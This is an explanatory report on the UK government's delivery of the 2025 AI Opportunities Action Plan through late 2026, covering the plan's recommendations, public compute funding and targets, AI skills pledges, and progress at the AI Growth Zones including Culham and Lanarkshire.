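# Carrying out the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2025

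## What did the plan promise, and who was responsible for carrying it out?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations for expanding the United Kingdom's computing power, AI skills and use of AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped the previous government organise the first global AI safety summit in 2023, wrote it at the request of Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025, along with the government's reply to each recommendation. A year later ministers announced that they had met 38 of the 50 actions. That count measures progress against what they had agreed to do, which was often less than Clifford recommended.

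### The 50 recommendations

Clifford's case in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) rests on his judgment that, although nobody can say what AI will look like in a decade, preparing too little is much riskier than preparing too much. If progress slows, he argued, the country still gains from today's systems and better infrastructure. If progress continues, others will decide the future of science and work in a country with no stake in the technology.

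The plan's 50 recommendations fall into three parts. Thirty concern foundations: computing infrastructure, data, skilled people and regulation. Another 19 concern the use of AI in public services and business, where Clifford wanted departments to try tools on a small scale and then spread the ones that worked. The last is for a new government unit that would work with private companies to secure a British share in the most advanced AI.

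Much of the first part is about "compute", the processing power that AI needs, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use it to build models from data (training) and then to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). Clifford sorted the compute available to Britain by who controls it. The public sector owns or allocates "sovereign" compute, private companies own "domestic" compute on British soil, and foreign partners share "international" compute by agreement. He expected the sovereign part to be the smallest. It includes the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers and cloud capacity open to British researchers and firms, which he wanted to expand twentyfold by 2030. For domestic compute he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where the government would speed up planning permission and the supply of electricity. Unlike supercomputers, which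 the government can buy itself, these zones depend on companies deciding to build there.

The industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The government's first zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, was to start at 100MW, enough to run 100,000 one-kilowatt heaters at once.

### What the government agreed to

Starmer endorsed the plan and promised to take its recommendations forward. In the table of replies in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, partially agreed to two, and answered one by pointing to a consultation. The law firm Wiggin arrived at the same count in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. But the press, including Nugent (2025) in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, took Starmer's promise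 to cover all 50.

One of the partial agreements concerned a copyright-cleared data set of British media that the country could license abroad for training AI. DSIT and the culture department would only "consider the potential role of government" in it. The other concerned Clifford's call for easier entry for graduates of leading AI universities that the High Potential Individual visa did not cover, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology. Ministers replied by listing existing visas. The consultation was about text and data mining, the bulk copying of works so that software can analyse them. Clifford had called for rules at least as competitive as the EU's and said the uncertainty had "gone on too long".

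Agreeing to a recommendation could also commit the government to fairly little. DSIT said it would "explore" how to take forward six of the seven recommendations on data. Clifford wanted a long-term infrastructure plan backed by a ten-year investment commitment, but DSIT committed to a ten-year roadmap. He wanted the government to require every regulator to publish a report each year on how it had helped AI innovation. Under the agreed version, departments would request reports from regulators with significant AI activities. He also proposed paying government AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate, and DSIT replied that it would build on existing work to hire external talent.

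The table gave deadlines for the actions but no funding. The Treasury allocated £2 billion to the plan later, on 11 June 2025, in the Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years.

### The people in charge

In 2025, DSIT was listed as responsible for nearly every action in the plan, though other departments, including education and business, shared some of the work. Kyle created an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to track progress across government and report to him.

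Clifford stayed on as an adviser. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he was to advise ministers on carrying out the plan, alongside the new unit. His advice was to cover how to grow the AI sector, spread the use of AI, attract talented people and strengthen Britain's own AI capability. He was also to act as an ambassador to the leading AI companies. The role was unpaid, and he reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

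Clifford's appointment came with strict conditions because he held shares in dozens of technology companies. He could make no new investments in AI businesses during his term, had to stay out of public procurement decisions, and agreed to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty, which he did. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates the appointment from 13 January 2025 to 12 January 2026. DSIT last updated that page in February 2025, so the end date is the planned one. In June Clifford announced that he would leave at the end of July for family reasons. Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reports that he said work on the plan would continue and pointed to the £2 billion from the Spending Review. He also wrote that "there is so much more to do" to make AI go well for the country, but did not list what remained.

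He had no named successor at that point. Maria Luciana, an AI research associate at Cambridge, told the technology news site The Stack that his departure exposed "just how fragile the current architecture is". The government replied that it would build on his work.

On 15 August Starmer gave the post to Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. She split her time between the two jobs. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), her brief was to help the country gain the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. Unlike Clifford's, it did not mention carrying out the plan. In September Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary and the plan's lead minister.

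There is no evidence that Clifford's departure slowed the plan. The advisory post was empty for about two weeks. DSIT had promised a compute strategy for spring 2025 and published it in July as the Compute Roadmap, but that delay came while Clifford was still in post. Luciana's warning was a reasonable forecast, but an adviser does not sign contracts or connect data centres to the grid, and the officials who did that sort of work stayed in their jobs. When Leung left the role in 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK", in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Farewell tributes are usually generous, but this one suggests that the adviser's office stayed involved in the plan after Clifford left.

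### What "met" meant

On 29 January 2026 Kendall published a progress report and an online dashboard covering each action. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the data science team at Number 10 built the dashboard, and puts the total at 76%. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) says ministers had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Those are the commitments DSIT made in its January 2025 response, so the score reflects that response's softer wording. The score also counts every action equally, whether it calls for a guidance document or a twentyfold expansion of public computing.

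Growth Zones show the effect best. DSIT had committed to deliver the first zone at Culham, subject to a deal with a private partner, and to set out by spring 2025 how it would choose others. By January 2026 the government had designated five. Designating a zone means naming it, which doesn't require anything to have been built there. Yet techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reviewed the dashboard in *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) and listed "AI Growth Zone designation" among the areas of most notable progress. The government's anniversary infographic similarly describes zones as "designated" and £68 billion of investment as "pledged". In the progress report, ministers listed "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" among the jobs still ahead.

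Compute planning, also on techUK's list, is a simpler case because DSIT had promised a document and published one. The plan's last recommendation was partly carried out. The government created the unit Clifford wanted, called the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, and the unit had begun to pay for scientific data sets that such companies could use. But the progress report also lists "operationalising" the unit as work still to be done.

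Some of the claims were based on systems already in use. A new supercomputer at Bristol was switched on in July 2025, and AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Ministers could also fairly argue that a first year has to be spent setting up institutions and budgets. Starmer said the government had "moved decisively from ambition to delivery", but the entry on Growth Zones does not support this. Kendall was more modest at an event the day before publication, saying Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the number or size of its data centres.

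techUK welcomed the update and made its criticism politely. The actions closest to everyday effect were the unfinished ones: taking pilots national, building AI into public services, helping small firms adopt it, and settling regulatory uncertainty. Success, techUK wrote, would depend less on actions "completed on paper" than on whether organisations used AI at scale. Government research from the same week had found that British businesses were adopting it cautiously and unevenly.

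### Regulation

The government made much less progress on regulation than on the rest of the plan. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gave the government "a solid C" overall and counted only half of the regulation recommendations as met. If the firm meant the plan's eight regulation recommendations, the government met four of them, compared with 34 of the other 42 (81%). MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, also reported that only some of the regulatory tasks were complete.

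The government had mostly provided money and made preparations. The Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million. Regulators received smaller sums to build up their knowledge of AI, and an £11 million fund for testing and assurance tools was due to take its first applications in spring 2026. Individual regulators had opened or extended sandboxes for medical devices and finance, which let firms try products under supervision with some rules relaxed. A proposed sandbox for the whole economy, the "AI Growth Lab", had only reached the call for evidence stage. Regulators had not yet started issuing the yearly reports.

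Lewis Silkin found no work on reforming text and data mining rules, though it conceded that the EU's position was a poor target to match because it was shifting. The two recommendations that ministers had accepted only in part had progressed further. Twelve cultural institutions were piloting a marketplace for licensing digitised collections, and the government reported that it had widened the High Potential Individual visa.

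In January 2025 DSIT promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body, so Lewis Silkin was not quite right to say that stronger AI legislation had never been among the commitments. The regulation chapter of the progress report mentions neither plan. The firm suspected a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulating AI made other governments less willing to act. This is a guess about motive, but it is consistent with the omission.

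### Who owned the plan by late 2026

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, broke up DSIT, the department that had made most of these promises. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, and digital government went to the culture department. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In practice, a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet was now responsible for the plan. Narayan leads it and attends Cabinet, and the former science minister Lord Vallance chairs it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott became its director general in August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)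 reported. Leung left the adviser's post at the end of September, and Burnham was still looking for a replacement in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop objected that the AI minister now answers for work in two departments, neither of which houses the government's digital service or its in-house AI team. Having a minister at Cabinet may partly make up for this.

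On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package ahead of the Budget. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) put it at more than £600 million, and on Budget day Koopman's *Budget 2026* put it at more than £700 million. Two of the items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) continue the 2025 plan: an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. Larger amounts, £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence, go to purposes outside the 2025 plan's 50 recommendations. Although the Treasury's title calls it a plan, the package is a list of spending commitments that adds to parts of the 2025 plan without replacing it.

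## What did the June 2025 money and pledges deliver in computing power and skills?

Most of the public computing money announced in June 2025 replaced funding cut in August 2024. That month, a few weeks after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects that the Conservatives had promised. According to Holyrood's *Scottish supercomputer project hit by £1.3bn UK Government budget cut*, £800 million of that was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent £31 million on infrastructure to house it. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Ministers did not cut a further £300 million that the AIRR had already received.

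### The money dropped in 2024 and restored in 2025

DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money without allocating it in the department's budget. A government spokesperson attributed the decision to "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". Andrew Griffith, the shadow science secretary, said no one should be fooled by this. He argued that the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion a year and that their manifesto had promised another 10%. His party also claimed that DSIT had underspent its current-year budget.

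Both accounts could be true. An underspend in one year does not pay for an £800 million machine over several years, so the Conservative reply does not show that the money was there. But officials had acted as if it was coming. Data Center Dynamics (2023) reported that in autumn 2023 officials invited suppliers to discuss a hardware contract worth about £348 million, with the first phase to be finished by December 2025.

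The government reversed its earlier cuts in June 2025. Starmer announced £1 billion for AI computing at the opening of London Tech Week, and a few days later the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, used the Spending Review to commit up to £750 million to Edinburgh. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* called the new project "very similar" to the old one. The government had now promised the AIRR twice the funding it had lost, and Edinburgh slightly less than it had lost. Edinburgh's project was also delayed, and its replacement machine is now due in early 2028.

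### Twenty times more by 2030

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in July 2025, set out how DSIT would spend the money. The AIRR would grow from 21 "AI exaFLOPs" to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second, and "AI" means the calculations use less precise numbers than scientific computing normally does.

DSIT planned to combine purpose-built supercomputers with rented cloud computing for the new capacity. The supercomputers, whose chips are wired closely together, would train models, while the cloud would cover sudden peaks in demand and much of the inference. DSIT also wanted private partners to help design, build and possibly run the new systems, and it planned a single website, AIRRPORT, to give users access to all the systems.

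DSIT also changed the rules on access, which it believed had rewarded keeping the machines busy over producing important results. Under the principle of "inclusivity, but not equality", academics, public bodies and companies could still apply for short projects through a general track, but larger and longer allocations would go to national priorities such as fusion, materials science and medical research. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit would each get an unspecified amount of reserved capacity and decide how to use it. techUK welcomed the direction but wanted more detail on how the government would bring together scattered talent, infrastructure and governance.

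To grow twentyfold in five years, the AIRR would have to grow by about 82% a year. That is fast for a public programme, but in the same document DSIT expected demand for compute at the frontier of AI, where companies develop the most advanced models, to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that forecast also starts from 2025, frontier demand would grow about 6.3-fold each year. The AIRR would then be 500 times smaller relative to that demand in 2030 than in 2025, even if it hit its target exactly.

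The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody designed the AIRR to compete with the leading AI companies. Its users need enough computing power to test ideas, adapt existing models and do science. But serious experiments in their field keep getting larger, and DSIT gave no separate forecast of these users' needs.

The target also depends on computing getting much cheaper. If the AIRR's first £300 million bought its first 21 AI exaFLOPs, each cost about £14 million. The next £1 billion has to buy 399 more, at about £2.5 million each. Newer chips do far more calculations per pound, which is a good reason to buy late, as DSIT planned to do. It set aside about £250 million for the first stage and about £750 million for expansion from 2027, and expected annual spending to pass £300 million in 2029.

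### What the exaFLOPs measure

AI exaFLOPs are a poor measure for comparing the AIRR with the Edinburgh supercomputer. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits mean more precision. Simulations of weather or aircraft engines usually need 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, so AI chips can use 16 or 8 bits and do many more calculations in the same time. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine that supplies nearly all of the AIRR's 21 AI exaFLOPs, reaches only about 0.2 exaFLOPs on the 64-bit test used to rank the world's supercomputers.

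*UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reports that EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, expects the new machine to deliver at least one exaFLOP, about fifty times as much as ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer. This figure appears to be on the scientific scale, since ARCHER2 is rated for 64-bit work, so it is probably not directly comparable with the AIRR's 21 exaFLOPs. On the scientific scale, the new machine would be about five times as powerful as Isambard-AI.

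The choice of precision also affects the 2030 target. DSIT's explanation of an AI exaFLOP does not specify how many bits the calculations use. Some newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, and counting their 4-bit speed would bring the AIRR closer to 420 without making any 8-bit job run faster.

Ministers have also described the funding inconsistently. In the roadmap, "up to £2 billion" covered all public compute: over £1 billion for the AIRR, up to £750 million for Edinburgh, and the rest for items such as support centres and software. In January 2026, Starmer wrote in his foreword to DSIT's one-year report that the government had "committed £2 billion to expand UK compute capacity twentyfold by 2030". This roughly doubles the cost of the twentyfold expansion and applies a target for one public programme to the whole country, where most compute is private. Three days earlier, the UK government's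 *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) had given the correct split but changed "up to £2 billion" to "over £2 billion".

### Bristol and Cambridge

Isambard-AI went into full service in July 2025, but the money announced in June did not pay for it. The machine belongs to the AIRR's first phase, which survived the 2024 cuts. By July, researchers had been using many of the AIRR's new chips for six months under an early access scheme. Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* names Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel as the AIRR's industrial partners. HPE built Isambard-AI with Nvidia chips, while Dell and Intel supplied Dawn, the older and smaller machine at Cambridge.

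DSIT reported a tenfold rise in AI compute capacity, from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025. The rise came from a Conservative programme that Labour had kept, though Labour can take credit for finishing the machine and opening it to users. One user, a small British company called Astronomical AI, has trained models on CT scans for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy.

The first addition after the Spending Review was at Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity there sixfold by the spring. DSIT paid £16 million and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, paid £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The money funded Zenith, a machine with AMD's MI355X chips in Dell servers and software from StackHPC, a British firm.

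Baldock (2026) reported on 11 June, in *AMD, Dell and University of Cambridge set SAIL on AI lab*, that the University of Cambridge had officially launched Zenith alongside the announcement of a new AI laboratory. Scientists were already using Zenith by then. A project involving the Alan Turing Institute and the British Antarctic Survey had retrained its Arctic sea ice forecasting model on it and made the model more accurate. Cambridge's deadline was spring, which it either met or missed by days, depending on the date used for the end of the season.

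Zenith still leaves the AIRR far short of 420 AI exaFLOPs. Dawn was already running in 2024, when the total was 2 AI exaFLOPs, so six times Dawn's capacity is at most 12. That puts the whole AIRR at about 31 at most. Steady growth of 82% a year would have taken it to 38 by the summer of 2026. DSIT never promised steady growth, but the shortfall means later purchases will have to add more capacity to reach 420.

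Those purchases are at an early stage. DSIT had planned to start buying cloud capacity in 2025 and later earmarked up to £250 million for it. *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026), updated on 29 July 2026, still describes the cloud service as yet to be added.

The same notice invited organisations to offer a site for a new £750 million AIRR supercomputer, which Starmer had announced at London Tech Week that June. This is a different machine from Edinburgh's, despite the identical price. The sum matches what the roadmap had set aside for AIRR expansion from 2027, so it is probably the same money with a project attached. DSIT planned to spend:

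- £150 million on a promise to buy new kinds of inference chip, made in advance to encourage companies to develop them
- £250 million on more specialised hardware
- £350 million on established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure

The first phase should go live in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30. DSIT had no host for the service in July and did not say how many exaFLOPs it would provide, so nobody outside government can check whether it would close the gap. If the second phase is delayed by a year, the AIRR will probably miss its 2030 target.

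### Edinburgh's lost year

The building for Edinburgh's supercomputer is under construction, but the computer has not been ordered. In the timeline at the end of the roadmap, DSIT expected the machine in "early 2027". The date is now early 2028, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

The purchase started slowly. UKRI (2025) told suppliers in October 2025 that it would soon tender for the hardware and arranged to meet them at a conference in November. On 30 July 2026, UKRI (2026) announced that it would buy the machine outside the normal procurement law, citing government guidance on national security. It had given suppliers a budget of £300 million to £330 million including VAT, slightly less than the hardware budget for the cancelled machine. EPCC (2026) said in its autumn newsletter that the procurement had begun at the end of July and that it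 expected a winner in early 2027, when, according to the roadmap's timeline, the machine would already be running.

Construction is going better. The University of Edinburgh's *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project* lists a £53.6 million contract with the main contractor, Robertson Construction, which started on 25 May 2026. The steel frame was complete by September, and EPCC says the work is on schedule. The extension will raise the computer room's power supply from 6MW to 30MW, with 24MW for the supercomputer. But the contract runs until 17 December 2027, and the service is supposed to start by the end of March 2028. Unless the supplier can install equipment while the builders are still there, it will have about three months to install and test one of the largest computers in Europe.

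The delay will affect researchers because UKRI has decided that ARCHER2 will close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, director of EPCC, which runs ARCHER2, called the decision inexplicable. EPCC has an obvious interest in keeping the machine open, but DSIT had made much the same argument in the roadmap. The department warned of a "cliff-edge" as old systems reached the end of their lives and promised funding to prevent another.

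Smaller National Compute Resources at Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London should provide some cover during the wait for the new national machine. They were expected to be running by autumn 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*. The university describes its own, Cirrus, as a complement to the national machine, which will handle the very large calculations. Parsons also saw a benefit in the wait, because it has given scientists time to adapt commonly used programs to the new machine's type of chip.

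### From 7.5 million workers to 10 million

The government made its main skills promises around London Tech Week in June 2025. With technology companies including Google and Microsoft, it pledged to train 7.5 million workers, about a fifth of the British workforce, in AI skills by 2030. It also announced TechFirst, a £187 million programme to bring more people into technology careers.

By January 2026 the first target had risen to 10 million. DSIT said in its one-year report that it and its industry partners had delivered more than one million free AI courses towards that goal, and that it had launched AI Skills Boost, a website offering free training nationwide.

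The one million figure counts courses taken, so fewer than one million of the target ten million workers may have been trained. Someone who takes four courses adds four to the course total but only one to the number of workers trained. If learners took two courses each on average, the million courses reached about 500,000 people, or 5% of the target.

"Delivered" is also vague, since it could mean that people finished a course or only that they signed up for one. In its account of the programme, DSIT does not define the word, set a minimum course length or give a completion rate. An introduction to chatbots may therefore count the same as weeks of technical training. Short courses can still be useful, since many office workers need only to learn what the tools do well and where they make mistakes. But the government needs evidence of what people learned if it wants to claim that 10 million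 of them have "key AI skills".

Even on the most generous reading, the programme has to speed up to reach 10 million workers by the end of 2030. If the count began in June 2025 and every course went to a different person, it was reaching about 130,000 workers a month. It would need to average about 150,000 a month from January 2026. A free online programme could achieve that, and more easily if it defines a course loosely.

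DSIT cited no independent evaluation of the courses. The companies providing them are poorly placed to judge them, because they benefit when more people learn to use AI products. techUK, which speaks for the same industry, praised the "breadth of programmes now in motion", which describes activity rather than results. A proper evaluation would count individual people, test their skills before and after the courses, and check some months later whether they were using the training at work. DSIT's new unit on AI and the future of work could commission one. The unit has a panel of business and trade union experts, and its stated job is to study AI's effects on the economy and the labour market.

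TechFirst is easier to track because it pays for places that can be counted, but most of those places were still empty in January 2026. Its undergraduate scholarship scheme, TechGrad, had begun recruiting up to 350 students for a first group in 2026, with plans for up to 900 a year from 2026/27. DSIT had committed £7.8 million to help universities develop practical AI courses and graduate traineeships. It had also launched the Spärck AI scholarships, which cover tuition and living costs for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. Degrees take years, so the lack of graduates after seven months does not show that the programme is failing. DSIT did not say how much of the £187 million budget had been spent.

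The government's anniversary infographic also lists 200,000 people studying AI-related subjects in higher education. Universities were teaching such students long before the plan, so this figure is a baseline.

The clearest result, though much smaller, was in hiring AI specialists for government. Clifford had wanted the government to recruit them the way top technology companies do, and DSIT set up a headhunting team with staff from companies such as Google DeepMind. The department credits the team with increasing the AI Security Institute's technical staff to more than 100, including people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The institute was recruiting before the plan existed, so the team did not recruit all of them.

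## What has been built at Culham and the other AI Growth Zones?

There is no clear evidence that a large new AI data centre had opened in any of the five AI Growth Zones by the end of November 2026. Lanarkshire seems to have got furthest, with bank finance agreed and building work under way. Culham, the first zone the government named, had land and a powerful grid connection but apparently no company to build a data centre there.

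### What a zone receives

Designation as an AI Growth Zone helps companies at a site with electricity and planning permission, which DSIT considers the biggest obstacles to building data centres. The government published the details in DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) on 13 November 2025, after it had already named Culham and the North East.

DSIT promised zones priority for grid capacity that other projects give up, and a way to reserve capacity at a particular connection point. It also said it would explore letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network companies. It claimed the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

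Data centres in some zones will also pay less for electricity. Scotland and northern England sometimes generate more wind power than the grid can carry elsewhere, and managing the surplus costs money. Data centres nearby can use some of it, so DSIT proposed to pass on the saving as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It estimated that a 500MW data centre would save up to £80 million a year, which at the Scottish rate implies running at about three-quarters of full power. The same data centre in the North East would save about £47 million.

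DSIT wanted national planning guidance to give zones "significant weight" and wanted ministers to take over stalled applications. It set aside £4.5 million for specialists to help councils assess data centres. Councils in England will keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, from their zones for 25 years. DSIT expected this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Each zone also gets up to £5 million for local AI adoption, research and start-ups.

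The North East benefits most from these measures and the two Welsh zones least. Only the North East and Lanarkshire are in regions with an electricity discount, and the business rates rule and most of the planning changes apply only in England, though DSIT said it would work with the devolved governments on planning. The discounts and the business rates rule were not due to start until April 2027, so neither had helped any zone by late 2026.

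### The targets for 2030

In the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the UK government forecast that the country would need at least 6GW (6,000MW) of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its data centre capacity at the time of the forecast. It wanted a core group of zones able to supply at least 500MW each by 2030, with at least one above 1GW.

Five zones at 500MW each would provide 2.5GW, or about 42% of the total. If one of them reached 1GW, the share would rise to half. The rest would have to come from data centres outside the zones, where there is less government help.

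Computer Weekly counted about 1.59GW of installed capacity at just under 190 sites. Projects that already have planning consent and are due by 2030 would bring this to 4.9GW, 1.1GW short of the government's target. Closing that gap would require many quick approvals, with construction starting in 2027 if a data centre takes three years to build. The real gap is probably larger, because the target covers only AI-capable capacity and many existing data centres are old and small.

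### Culham's grid connection

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs the Culham fusion research campus, was looking for a data centre partner before the plan existed. Its experimental fusion machine, the Joint European Torus (JET), had closed, leaving an unusually large electricity supply. Culham also had spare land, a security fence and good links to London. UKAEA advertised the site in July 2024 in *Partnership opportunity for a Mission led AI & Simulation Supercomputing Centre* (2024).

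JET needed huge amounts of power in short bursts, and Culham's power connection can deliver 575MW at its peak but only 144MW continuously. A data centre runs day and night, so it needs continuous power. UKAEA offered developers about 100MW.

After the government named Culham as the first zone, UKAEA advertised again in February 2025. *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025) offered about 10 acres along with the 100MW. UKAEA expected up to 20MW of the data centre to be available for fusion and other research. It held an information day in March and planned to publish a contract notice around 1 May.

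UKAEA published its formal call, *Invitation to Express Interest*, on 12 August. It now said it might accept proposals for more than 100MW, "potentially up to a maximum limit of 500MW". The roadmap, published a month earlier, expected a core zone to have at least 500MW, so Culham could meet that expectation only at its upper limit. That limit was also about three and a half times the continuous power that the campus had advertised in 2024.

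UKAEA wanted the successful bidder to be a long-term partner that would build a data centre, draw up a plan for the whole campus, find the money and redevelop the site plot by plot. This may suit UKAEA, which needs new buildings for fusion research, but a data centre company would have to become a property developer or team up with one.

Bids were due by 15 September 2025, and UKAEA planned to invite companies to the next stage in October. There is no public sign that it has since appointed a developer. *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (Oxford Clarion, 30 November 2026) still listed the zone among the county's "proposed" data centres. UKAEA could be negotiating in private, but ministers would have good reason to announce a developer for their first zone.

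Planning records are consistent with a slow start. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, compared with five in 2024. These numbers are small and cover the whole district. They are also weak evidence about whether faster planning works, since it can only help once developers apply. If a data centre takes three years to build, Culham needs a developer and planning permission during 2027 to have one running by the end of 2030.

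### Sunrise

The government has paid for a much smaller computer at Culham, a £45 million AI supercomputer for fusion research called Sunrise. Ministers announced it on 16 March 2026. It will draw 1.4MW, 1.4% of the power UKAEA offered to developers. Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) gave October as the expected start of operations. It is unclear whether Sunrise met that date.

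On 14 September UKAEA agreed with the US Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory to explore linking Sunrise to Princeton's computing platform. Researchers could then train the same AI models on data from two similar fusion machines, which should make the models' predictions less dependent on the peculiarities of either machine. UKAEA's announcement, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026), describes Sunrise as the first phase of the growth zone's computing infrastructure.

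This is a generous use of the term, because Sunrise is a publicly funded research machine and the plan's case for growth zones was that they would attract private data centres. Sunrise could be very useful to fusion scientists, but even if it is running, the government will not have met its original aim for Culham.

### The North East

The government named the North East zone in September 2025 and said it could attract up to £20 billion. The largest known project is at Blyth in Northumberland, where the investment firm Blackstone plans a £10 billion data centre campus, according to Macfarlanes' *data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*. Blackstone owns QTS, the company developing the site.

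The £20 billion was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not committed money. DSIT described it this way in reply to a freedom of information request for *Zoned Out* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) quotes the reply. EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous writer, advised on the Spotlight report and opposes the zones, but the description is DSIT's own.

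EuropeanPowell also points out that ten large data centres in the region received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the zone existed, and that no more were planned. Choosing sites that are nearly ready makes sense if the aim is speed, but the government cannot credit the zone with investment that companies had already decided to make. Designation may still help these projects get power sooner and, from 2027, more cheaply. It is unclear how many of the ten were under construction by late 2026.

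At the same time, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a partnership with the data centre company Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia. The project was to use several sites, including Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, which is in the zone. OpenAI committed only to exploring renting chips through the project, and there is no evidence that it was using any at Cobalt Park by late 2026.

### North and South Wales

The government announced the North Wales zone and the support package on 13 November 2025. The zone covers sites in Anglesey and Gwynedd, and a minister promised 3,450 local jobs in a statement to the UK Parliament. The South Wales zone followed later that month. One of its main developers is Vantage, an American data centre company with a site at Bridgend.

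In its January 2026 progress report, DSIT cited the small modular nuclear reactors planned for North Wales as an example of putting zones "near renewable power". Nuclear power is low-carbon but not renewable, and Britain does not yet have a small modular reactor in operation. A data centre that opens in North Wales this decade will almost certainly have to get its electricity elsewhere.

Neither Welsh zone has a clear public record of construction since designation. South Wales had a data centre industry before 2025, so counting every building in the area would exaggerate the zone's effect.

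### Lanarkshire

Lanarkshire became an AI Growth Zone on 29 January 2026, the day of the progress report. The Scottish company DataVita is developing it with CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI computing. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government promised £8.2 billion of private investment, more than 3,400 jobs and £540 million for the local community over 15 years.

According to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026), the Guardian reported in July that the developers had misrepresented their plans to bring "a nuclear reactor's worth of power" to the Lanarkshire site. The zone's appeal depends on that power, and DSIT had cited the zone's planned microgrid, a local electricity network, as another example of sustainable computing.

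Six weeks later the government announced that the zone had secured £300 million. In the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), DataVita's managing director, Danny Quinn, said that work was "well advanced on site" and that "every megawatt is contracted". This did not answer the Guardian's findings. Quinn may well be right about the buildings that the £300 million will pay for, which are an extension to DataVita's existing data centre, DV1, and a second data centre. But the funding does little to show how the company would power the rest of an £8.2 billion development.

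Still, this is the best evidence of private money reaching any of the zones. The lenders include ING, ABN AMRO and Santander. The National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, guaranteed £202 million, or about two-thirds of the package, so taxpayers carry much of the risk. The fund's chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, argued that private finance is hard to find for new infrastructure on this scale. He may be right, but the guarantee makes the loans a weaker sign of the market's confidence in the zone.

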